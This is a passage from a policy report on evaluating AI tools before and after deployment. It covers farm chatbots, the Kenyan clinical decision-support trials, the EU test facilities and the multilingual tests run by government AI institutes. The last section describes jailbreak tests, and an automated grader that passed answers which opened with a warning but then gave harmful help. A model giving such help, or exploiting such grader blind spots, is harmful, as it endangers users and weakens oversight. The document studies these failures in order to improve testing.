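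If the chatbot passed, the centre would run a limited live trial, perhaps with two hundred farmers for a few weeks. An agronomist would approve any pesticide advice before it went out, and the centre would stop the trial if a dangerous answer got through. The trial would reveal problems that graders cannot see. *Beyond the model*, by Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues, describes an app whose users had trouble finding the buttons for temperature, price and language because they tapped the text labels instead of the icons.

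Farmers' satisfaction is a poor substitute for these checks. In a survey of more than 800 users of the Kenya and Bihar services, farmers were more willing to recommend them than is typical for digital farm services. Yet a third said the information was not easy to understand, even though 30 percent of those surveyed had a degree or similar qualification. Half of those who had not followed the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. Testing whether a service improves harvests or health requires a separate, larger and longer trial.

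The final report should give results for each language and group, along with the version tested and the number of answers graded. It could recommend a partial launch, for example in Swahili but not yet in Gikuyu, or with a person answering all questions about doses. The recommendation has force only if the ministry agreed at intake to follow it, or if the developer's contract makes payment depend on a pass.

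A passing result also goes out of date. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* warns that deployed systems change as suppliers update models and add features. A new model, language or set of source documents should trigger a retest. The centre could rerun its stored questions automatically and have experts grade a fresh random sample. The ministry's contract would have to require the supplier to announce updates, because the centre might not otherwise know about them.

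### How many answers to grade

Suppose the graders find no serious errors in 300 answers. The true rate may still be above zero. If 1 percent of all answers contained a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 answers without one would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent. So the centre can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. As a shortcut, the 95 percent upper limit after *n* answers with no serious errors is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

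One percent may still be too high. Even with this result, a service that gives 100,000 answers a month could make almost 1,000 serious errors in that time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 answers without a serious error.

The result also applies only to the kind of user and language in the sample. Good answers in Swahili are little evidence of good answers in Gikuyu. With ten languages, four user groups and 300 answers for each combination, the centre would have to grade 12,000 answers. If two graders each spent three minutes on every answer, the grading would take 1,200 hours, about sixty times as long as a GIZ assessment. With twenty graders, two per language, each would work 60 hours.

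A shared centre can afford this. At an assumed €20 an hour, the grading would cost €24,000, or €2,400 per language. GIZ estimates that a simple chatbot costs about €30,000 to build and a complex multilingual one about €120,000, with advice costing extra. Writing questions, settling disagreements and running the live trial would add to the cost of testing.

Computing would add less. Ireri and colleagues say output from the best closed models costs $10 or more per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a large model wrote 1,000 tokens about each of the 12,000 answers, that would cost about $120, plus a charge for the text it reads. They also give a figure of $6,000 a month for a project using 50 million tokens, although at $10 per million the output would cost only $500. Hardware for running the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000, but a chatbot test usually doesn't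 need it.

A rule that allows no serious errors in any of the forty combinations would be too strict. If a chatbot's true rate of serious errors were one in 1,000, a tenth of the 1 percent limit, each combination would still have a 26 percent chance of containing at least one, so about ten of the forty would fail by chance. The centre could instead judge each language on all 1,200 of its answers. If six or fewer contained serious errors, the centre could be 95 percent confident that the true rate for that language was below 1 percent. But all six errors might come from one group, such as women using basic phones, so the centre should grade more answers from any group where errors cluster.

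Rejecting a bad system costs much less than approving a good one, because grading can stop sooner. If 5 percent of answers contain serious errors, graders will find the first after about 20 answers on average, or two hours of work. A centre short of money should start with the languages in which it expects the system to perform worst, and send the system back as soon as the errors exceed the limit.

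All of this assumes that the questions are a fair sample and that the graders notice the errors. Thirty questions, each phrased in ten ways, provide much less evidence than 300 separate ones. If the graders miss one serious error in five, 300 apparently good answers put the limit at about 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent.

### Sharing the questions

Good test questions take a lot of work, so ministries would waste effort if each wrote its own. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that local-language test materials should be treated as shared infrastructure. Some already exist. By April 2025, Digital Green, a non-profit that runs one of the five farm advice services, had 5,000 checked questions and answers for Bihar in English and Hindi, and was expanding to other Indian states and to Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Brazil.

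Developers can train a model on published questions and raise its score without improving its advice, so Collis and colleagues kept their 114 questions private. A regional centre could publish its methods and some example questions, keep the rest secret, and replace part of the set each year. It would be better suited to this than a company that also sells chatbots.

Countries can share test questions more easily than answers. Kenya and Tanzania could use the same Swahili question about a maize pest, but the right answer may depend on which pesticides each country allows, what the farmer grew last season and what the farmer can afford. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write non-trivial questions that had one correct answer everywhere. A shared set of questions would therefore need a separate answer key for each country, and local agronomists to keep each key up to date.

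## Clinical decision tools: testing from first use to health outcomes

A health chatbot could pass the test described above without improving any patient's health, and few developers find out whether their tools improve it. Of the 1,357 AI medical devices the United States had cleared by December 2025, Lunde found only three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). American clearance often helps developers sell their devices in poorer countries, where trials are rare. Vota reports that only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries (*Apply Now*, 2026).

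### Evidence for AI in Health

Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) is a $60 million attempt to fill this gap. Wellcome, a British health research foundation, is funding it over three years with the Gates Foundation and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. The funders promise in Wellcome's launch announcement, *EVAH*, to make all the findings free to read.

EVAH opened its first call for proposals in February 2026. The call covered clinical decision support tools, meaning software that advises health workers on matters such as diagnosis, treatment or referral. The users had to be frontline staff in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. EVAH excluded apps for patients, and chatbots that are separate from a health worker's normal routine.

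EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered grants of two sizes. Pathway A pays up to $1 million over 3 to 12 months to study a tool in early use, including whether staff can use it safely and how it fits into their work. Pathway B pays up to $3 million over 12 to 24 months to measure a mature tool's effects on patients or the health system. A simple before-and-after comparison, like the one of Robot Laura in Curitiba, would generally not qualify. Neither pathway pays for product development, and both require evidence from earlier tests that the tool works, so someone else has to fund those tests.

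The lead organisation had to be registered and active in one of the three regions, with the project leader based there, and at least 80 percent of the money had to go to organisations in those regions. The rules on independence were looser. EVAH (2026) allowed an AI company to lead a bid, and allowed one organisation to both run a tool and evaluate it if it managed the conflict of interest. It encouraged but did not require applicants to compare results by sex, age and place.

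The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research network known for randomised trials, and the African Population and Health Research Center organised the expert reviews, and the three foundations chose the winners. EVAH's *Research Projects* lists a randomised trial of a tool for childhood pneumonia in Malawi and a study of language-model advice in pharmacies in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Nigeria. An Ethiopian team is running a crossover study, in which groups of clinics take turns working with and without the tool. Other teams are evaluating anaemia screening in Nepal, cervical screening in South Africa and support for antibiotic prescribing in Uganda.

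### From good answers to safe use

These projects have yet to report, but researchers have studied one such tool, Penda Health's AI Consult, at several stages. Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. AI Consult sends an officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns advice on diagnosis and treatment.

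Tests on written questions suggest that such models know enough to help. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers with those of Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six experienced family physicians graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The models scored higher in nine of eleven categories. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, and the doctors averaged 2.86. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in Rwanda, built from 5,609 questions that community health workers contributed.

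The Kenyan comparison is probably biased in the models' favour. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, they wrote by hand, and graders may have recognised a model's style. The nurses had also already gathered and written down the facts. In a clinic, an officer has to ask the right questions, examine the patient, and decide whether to take the advice.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked at that last step in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had used the first version of AI Consult. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, yet 7.8 percent of responses contained something potentially harmful. Some errors involved local conditions, as when the model flagged an oxygen reading of 95 percent as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's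 altitude.

Officers appeared to follow 58 percent of the harmful advice but only 22 percent of the helpful advice. The second figure seems to include cases in which the model offered no useful help, and would be about 25 percent without them. The remaining gap is still large, but it may reflect what following the advice required rather than how persuasive officers found it. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to correct a mistake already in the officer's notes. Helpful advice usually required officers to change something, whereas they could "follow" this kind of harmful advice by changing nothing, as they did in 62 percent of all visits.

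Penda's second version of the tool checks every visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. An officer must acknowledge a red alert but can still ignore it. In early 2025 Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of its officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of them. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

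OpenAI funded that study, helped to analyse it and selected the graders, although the graders did not know which officers had the tool. The graders saw only the notes, and software that prompts officers to write more could improve the notes more than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

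### The Nairobi trial

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was smaller but followed patients more closely. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. It assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool could also apply it to patients in the group without the tool.

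The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned after 3 and 14 days. Two doctors then judged each reported problem and counted the treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care, or suffered from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the other group.

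| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio, with the tool against without | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool, and an interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no effect. The notes clearly improved, but patients' health may not have improved.

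The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the rate was lower with the tool after adjusting for differences between officers and between clinics. Adjusting is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly, with one clinic supplying 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 percent of the others. Still, the evidence of a benefit is weak, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and even then is not statistically significant.

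The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 percent, which is a large effect to expect from software that only gives advice. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent would take around 40,000 patients, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. The trial's result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

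The result has other possible explanations. Penda already audited its officers' work, so there was less to improve than in a typical public clinic. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, and some officers in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Officers could also ignore the tool. Reviewers judged 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20 percent of them. During the earlier rollout, the tool had made little difference to how officers handled red alerts until managers coached them and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and the trial added no such incentives.

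The record review and the ignored alerts point to a problem with how people use the model. A ministry that had seen only the trial might conclude instead that the model knew too little, and one that had seen only the written test might have expected large health gains. Each result needed a different study design: blind grading for the answers, a review of real visits for staff behaviour, and a randomised comparison with follow-up for patients' health.

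The ministry would also want to know the cost. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system. The trial took place in one private urban network, so a rural clinic with unreliable internet access could get quite different results.

### Exposing patients in steps

Measuring health outcomes requires letting the tool affect patients, so a regional centre that took "before harm occurs" literally could never run a trial. A centre could instead expose more people to the tool in steps, and agree beforehand what would stop the process.

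Care without AI also harms people. In the 2024 records, reviewers found a safety concern in 37 percent of the officers' notes written before the tool gave any advice. If a tool prevents some of those mistakes, keeping it out of clinics for years would hurt patients. A centre could use a sequence like this one.

| Step | Patients exposed | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test questions | None | Serious errors exceed the agreed limit |
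| Shadow mode (a silent trial on live records) | None | Harmful advice exceeds the limit, or advice arrives too late to use |
| A few trained staff, with a senior clinician checking each case | A few hundred | Staff repeatedly act on harmful advice that the senior clinician has to reverse |
| Randomised rollout | Thousands | Treatment failures pass a preset number, or reviewers link a death to the tool |

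Penda did much of this, but audited the safety of the first version only after launch. Its own quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. If the true rate had been 7.8 percent, as the later reviewers found, the chance of seeing none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but the two groups probably also judged harm differently. A centre should define harm before launch and have outsiders apply the definition.

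Penda built a shadow mode for the second version, but used it mainly to see what the tool would have told officers in the comparison group. In live use, the tool slowed down so much when many officers used it at once that its advice came too late. Earlier testing had missed this problem, and Penda had to rewrite part of the software.

An independent safety board reviewed the randomised trial's data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the study. The researchers reported every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours. They reported 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no prespecified safety framework, so the trial can't rule out rare harms.

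A centre could calculate how many treatment failures should lead such a board to pause use of the tool. If treatment normally fails for 2 percent of patients, as it did at Penda, and the board first looks at the data after 500 patients have been treated with the tool, it should expect about ten failures. A rule to pause at 17 would stop a harmless tool about 3 percent of the time and a tool that doubled the failure rate about 78 percent of the time. The real figures would be somewhat worse because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

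That rule would not work for rarer harms. Only about 0.3 percent of patients in the trial died or went to hospital, so a group of 500 would include one or two such cases, and the board would probably not notice if the rate doubled. Someone therefore has to investigate each case.

It is also unclear who could require any of these steps. A company testing a new medicine normally needs a regulator's permission, but Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. An ethics committee, two county governments and the national research commission approved the trial. Their approval covered the research, and Penda had already been using an earlier version of the tool for more than a year.

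Model updates make testing harder. The trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and its results came out in June 2026, by which time newer models had surpassed GPT-4o. Penda designed AI Consult so that its model could be replaced easily. A centre could not run a new trial for every replacement, but it could repeat the tests with stored questions and in shadow mode, and run new trials only when the tool's function or users change.

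### What project grants leave behind

Like EVAH, the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact pays for such studies one at a time. It funds experiments in Africa and Asia to find out which AI tools bring real benefits, in health and other fields. J-PAL runs the alliance with IDinsight, another evaluation organisation. According to the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*, it started in October 2025 with £2.75 million, including £1 million from Britain. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the philanthropic funder Community Jameel are partners, and the alliance is part of a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google's charitable arm.

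Grants like these can have lasting benefits. The Nairobi researchers plan to release 2,000 expert-reviewed cases, with the officers' notes and the model's advice, which others could use to test new models. The work also builds skill, because the same Kenyan research programme, run by the Kenya Medical Research Institute and Wellcome, led the written test, the record review and the trial. EVAH requires local leadership, which may help more such teams to form.

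At the application stage, EVAH capped overheads such as rent and administration at 20 percent of direct costs, so they could take up at most about $167,000 of a $1 million grant. EVAH pays for software licences and computing only during the study. When the grant ends, a clinic has to cover these costs itself or stop using the tool. If it keeps the tool, there may be nobody responsible for retesting it after an update.

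A team that shows its tool is ready for an outcome trial may also have no funder for one. Teams can't move from Pathway A to Pathway B within one grant. In March 2026, EVAH said it expected teams to be able to apply for the larger grant in a later round, but it now says it has no further calls planned.

The grants also don't give anyone the power to demand a test. Applicants propose the tools, and a supplier that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Even a ministry that leads a bid needs access to the software. Bad results will be public, but the grant does not require other clinics to stop using the tool.

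EVAH's entire $60 million would pay for only twenty of its largest grants. One of those grants would cover the grading for more than a hundred chatbot tests at the earlier estimate of €24,000 each, but those tests would not measure anyone's health. Project grants suit outcome trials, which have a natural end, but are a poor way to fund retesting and monitoring, which must continue for as long as clinics use the tool. Funders could narrow this gap by paying for a year or two of monitoring after each trial and requiring teams to hand their test cases to a permanent body.

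## The European Union's shared test facilities

Since January 2023, the European Union (EU) has paid half the cost of four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try out AI products in hospitals, farms, factories and cities before selling them. Like a regional centre, the facilities serve many countries and test in realistic settings. But their clients are the companies that make AI, and no product has to pass a test at a facility before it goes on sale.

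### Four networks of test sites

Each facility covers one sector. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for medical AI and robots, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, and CitCom.ai for city services such as energy and transport. The EU has also funded a similar facility for the energy industry, EnerTEF, according to its research database, CORDIS.

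Each of the four facilities is spread across several sites. The Commission explained the design to applicants in 2021 and 2022, in guidance that TEF-Health has republished as *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. Each sector has one consortium, divided into nodes that usually correspond to countries. Every node must offer both on-site and remote testing. Smaller satellite sites, such as test farms, can add different soils or climates.

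Charité, Berlin's university hospital, coordinates TEF-Health's 52 partners in nine countries. agrifoodTEF has 34 partners, also in nine countries, and offers more than 200 services. By late 2024, CitCom.ai had 15 sites with 29 testing zones, more than 105 datasets and five "digital twins" (computer models of real places), according to the European Commission's *TEFs Networking the Networks* (2024).

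The Commission wanted to upgrade existing laboratories and test sites, and its grants could not pay for buildings. This is a cheap way to start only for a region that already has good laboratories.

### What a company brings and what it gets

To use the facilities, a company needs a product that works outside the laboratory but is not yet fully proven, roughly levels 6 to 8 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. At TEF-Health, small and medium-sized companies apply online for discounted tests, and experts take about nine weeks to score each application out of 100. The product's novelty, technical soundness and medical value count for 40 points. Another 45 depend on whether TEF-Health's services suit the company and would bring the product closer to market, and the last 15 on the company's budget and finances. There is no pass mark, so the hospitals and laboratories look at the scores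 and choose which companies to work with.

None of the criteria concerns how much harm the product could do. That is reasonable for a programme meant to promote innovation, but a centre meant to prevent harm would have to give priority to the most dangerous systems.

agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries* describes one completed test, of a robot made by Exobotic Technologies that sprays crops in plant nurseries. The Flemish agricultural research institute ILVO examined the robot in the laboratory and in the field. It used standard protocols and special measuring equipment to check the spray quality, the nozzle control and how accurately the robot applied the product. It also tested whether the satellite navigation was accurate to within centimetres. Field tests are needed because laboratory measurements, though precise, can't show whether the robot still hits the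 right plants on uneven ground.

Another test looked at how a change of setting affects a model. BEE Medic, which sells equipment to mental health clinics, wanted to know whether its camera-based model for tracking breathing would work on people who were free to move. In TEF-Health's *Bringing biofeedback from lab to life*, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg describes testing several such models on people who were moving and people who were still.

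TEF-Health assures companies that their test results stay with them. A company that gets a bad result can therefore fix the product, abandon it or sell it anyway without telling buyers about the test.

### What small companies pay

TEF-Health publishes a price list, which includes these services.

| Service | Provider | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check of a dataset | LNE, a French national test laboratory | €3,000 to €6,000 |
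| Performance test on stored data | LNE | €6,000 to €12,000 |
| Robustness test | LNE | €3,000 to €6,000 |
| Performance test in a virtual environment | LNE | €7,500 to €18,000 |
| Testing and evaluation of algorithms | Politecnico di Milano | €20,000 to €40,500 |
| Final usability evaluation of a surgical device | Lyon's public hospitals | €22,000 to €44,000 |

The first three together would cost between €12,000 and €24,000. Small and medium-sized companies in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area can get discounts worth up to €300,000 over three years if they have no owners from outside the area. TEF-Health does not say whether the listed prices include the discount. Some ranges for other services start at zero, which suggests that the lower figure is what a small company pays after the discount.

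Large companies and small companies from outside the EU pay full price. A Kenyan developer could buy a test, but it would take place in a European hospital with European patients' data.

### Who pays, and until when

The four facilities have a combined budget of about €220 million. The EU's Digital Europe Programme contributes half, or €110 million over five years, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions*. The Commission planned to give €30 million each to farming, health and manufacturing, and €20 million to cities. Matching funds would double these amounts to €60 million and €40 million, so each of the three larger facilities costs roughly as much as the whole EVAH programme.

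The matching half can come from national or regional governments, other EU funds or the partners' own money. Six of the nine countries in TEF-Health provide national funding. The Commission suggested that the EU and the country concerned each contribute about €5 million per node. Matching gives governments a stake in the facilities, but it favours countries that can afford to contribute. The Commission partly made up for this by insisting that small companies from any member state could use the facilities, whether or not their government had contributed.

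TEF-Health's funding ends on 31 December 2027, and the other three facilities started their five-year projects when TEF-Health did. The Commission required applicants to have a business plan for the period after the grants. It allowed the facilities to make a profit by then, but preferred them to reinvest any profit.

It is still unclear how the four facilities will survive after their funding runs out. They scheduled a meeting in Brussels for 18 November 2026, little more than a year before that happens, to discuss their "long-term sustainability", according to *xTEF "From Testing to Market"* by CoordinaTEF, the EU project that coordinates them. CoordinaTEF is also meant to analyse their business models.

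### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes its strictest testing and documentation duties on two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, decisions on welfare benefits and some kinds of biometric identification. The second is AI that is part of a product already covered by certain safety laws, such as a medical device or a lift.

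Neither group has to comply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

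The facilities need paying customers, and a legal duty to prove that products are safe could bring them. But under the delayed timetable, TEF-Health's grant ends seven months before the rules for medical devices apply, so it may have to start charging full prices before many companies have a legal reason to pay them.

Even then, the law will not require anyone to use a facility. It requires a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most Annex III systems, such as credit-scoring software, the developer does this check itself and can then declare that its product complies. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority.

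The procedure for products depends on existing safety law. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body will also assess the AI. Some other manufacturers can assess their own products if they follow official standards. Notified bodies that already work under product law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Machinery, which includes many farm and factory robots, will instead get equivalent AI requirements through its own safety law by August 2028.

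A developer can use a test facility's results as evidence that its product complies, or find and fix a fault before a notified body sees it. The Commission told applicants that the facilities "should not be seen as replacing certification bodies".

The facilities can also support regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision before it goes on the market. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. Unlike the facilities' ordinary services, a sandbox involves the regulator in the test, but developers still choose whether to enter one.

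European law only partly deals with differences between places. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that reflects the geographical and behavioural setting where people will use the system. Once a product complies, though, the company can generally sell it throughout the EU without a new test in each country. TEF-Health makes local testing easier, because its partners include hospitals in France, Portugal and Slovakia that offer data or clinical tests, but a company can still test a product in Rennes and sell it in Bratislava without testing it there.

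### Testing for the authorities

Article 84 of the AI Act comes closer to a regional evaluation centre. It requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would test systems at the request of the Commission or of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. They would also give independent technical advice, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84* sets out. Their purpose is to strengthen member states' ability to enforce the law, according to the European Commission's *Recital 152*.

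The main difference from the facilities is that the client is an authority, which can demand documents from a company and order it to withdraw a dangerous product. A bad result could therefore have consequences even if the company did not agree to the test. But these authorities mostly deal with products already on the market, so people may already have been hurt by the time an authority asks for a test.

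Article 84 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July revision did not change it. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any such structure. One of the existing facilities' partners might have the right equipment, but it would first have to show that it is independent of the companies it has been helping.

### Helping companies and judging them

The facilities' main purpose is to help European companies bring AI to market. When the facilities opened, supporters described them as a "safety filter" between new technology and the public, according to The Next Web's *EU launches four new testing facilities to develop responsible AI* (2023). These aims are often compatible, since a safer product is usually easier to sell, but they conflict when a test shows that a product should not be sold.

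Some of the partners both help develop products and test them. LNE offers subsidised help with writing a product's specifications, tests of the finished product, and certification. The research institute RISE quotes the robot maker Ekobot describing RISE as "an independent and involved party in our product development". RISE may well have been fair, but a buyer would want to know how involved it was before relying on its tests.

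The facilities also advertise their clients. agrifoodTEF's *FarmingGT* credits a weeding robot with "unmatched precision" and calls it "the answer" to organic farmers' problems. TEF-Health lists a pilot that aimed to "overcome the regulatory barrier preventing market introduction" of software that interprets heart recordings. That could simply mean gathering the evidence a regulator needs, but a neutral tester would first ask whether the software should reach the market.

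None of this proves that any result was biased. ILVO measured the spraying robot with standard protocols, which leave little room for favouritism. The Austrian institute Josephinum Research field-tested another sprayer, and agrifoodTEF's *Optronia* reasonably describes those tests as third-party verification. Bias is more likely where testers must use their own judgement, for example when deciding which errors are serious or which patients to include.

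Helping companies also has safety benefits. Developers may show an adviser a fault that they would hide from an inspector, and fixing it is cheaper before launch. A regional centre could both advise and inspect if it kept the two jobs separate. The AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy work that could compromise their independence. A centre could adopt a similar rule, so that staff who had advised a developer could not judge its product for a ministry.

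Another problem is what the facilities publish. agrifoodTEF has published 22 "success stories" and TEF-Health 11, two of which seem to describe the same hospital pilot. Even if each account is accurate, a hospital cannot tell from them how often products fail, or whether the one it is about to buy has failed.

The EU offers buyers separate help through its European Digital Innovation Hubs, which let companies and public bodies try out mature technology in their own surroundings before they pay for it. The Commission calls this service "test before invest". These trials are mainly meant to show whether the buyer would benefit, so someone would also have to check the risks to people who have no say in the purchase, such as patients or welfare applicants.

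### How much companies use the facilities

The European Commission reports in an undated account that agrifoodTEF's partners were delivering more than 50 services, and that the facility ultimately aimed to help over 5,000 innovators, at least three-quarters of them small or medium-sized companies. These numbers show how ambitious the target is, although they are not directly comparable, because one company can buy several services and many more companies may have signed up since.

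The number of users largely determines whether sharing a facility saves money. On a budget of €60 million, agrifoodTEF will have spent €12,000 per innovator if it reaches 5,000 of them, or €120,000 if it reaches 500. Some of the equipment and methods will remain useful after the grant.

TEF-Health asks both the tester and the company to fill in an evaluation form after each service, and sends regular summaries to the Commission and national funders. The summaries should show how many companies used the service and what they thought of it. To find out whether the tests prevented harm, the funders would also need to know which faults the testers found and whether the companies fixed them before launch. A regional centre should record these faults and fixes from the start, since they would be hard to reconstruct later.

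### What other regions would lack

The EU has advantages that would be hard to copy, including its common market. A developer may be willing to pay for expensive tests if the results help it to sell to 450 million people. It has much less reason to pay if every neighbouring country has its own rules and may ask for new tests.

The EU can also pass laws that apply directly in every member state. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, national governments cannot waive them to attract suppliers. Few other regional organisations have comparable power, so a centre elsewhere would probably need each country to pass its own law or sign an agreement.

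Because the EU has a shared budget, it could offer €110 million before any single government had to commit itself, and use that money to attract an equal amount. A region that depends on voluntary contributions would find it harder to start, because each government has a reason to wait for the others. It would probably also have fewer laboratories to upgrade, so it may need a larger budget than the European ones.

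Despite these advantages, the EU chose to let developers assess their own systems for most of the uses listed in Annex III, although it has the power to require independent tests. A region without a common legislature could still be stricter in government purchasing if its members agreed to buy only AI systems that had been independently tested.

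## Government AI institutes and Southeast Asia: sharing tests across borders

Countries without the EU's budget or lawmaking powers can still share tests. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already do so on a small scale. They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America or South Asia.

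The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a focus on the science of measuring AI. The network has published guidance and three joint tests. The tests compare testing methods and do not approve or reject products.

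### Guidance for outside evaluators

The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises third-party evaluators on automated tests, in which software puts existing questions to a model and grades the answers, often using another language model.

Much of the advice would help a new regional centre avoid basic mistakes. Evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because a model can be tuned to the questions it is tested on. They should check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. They should record which company hosts the model, because the same model can have different capabilities on different hosts. Otherwise a centre might test a compressed copy and reject a chatbot for faults that the ministry's version does not have.

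But the document leaves out most of the work that only a regional centre would do. It does not cover writing new tests, interpreting results, testing AI agents, or finding out whether a tool helps people do a task better. It also leaves open which steps evaluators with little money should put first. France's institute has addressed that question separately, advising evaluators to start from the decision that a result will inform and to run light tests before expensive ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

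### Two models in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in November 2024 on a single open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to compare how its members worked. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, in early 2025, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

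The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. These covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore's institute tested the models with Moonshot, its own free software. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people fluent in the language then graded the answers.

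Human graders judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Acceptability rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

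The automated grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. They disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the automated grader accepted it. For example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The automated grader passed this answer and the human grader failed it.

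Errors of this size could hide the differences the test was meant to measure. If every disagreement in Telugu were a harmful answer that the grader marked as safe, a model with a true score of 75 percent would appear to score 90 percent. The Japanese result shows that a centre can't assume automated grading works well in a language just because there is plenty of text in it.

A test may not transfer even between places that share a language. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer described anything illegal there.

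### Agents, fraud and leaked data

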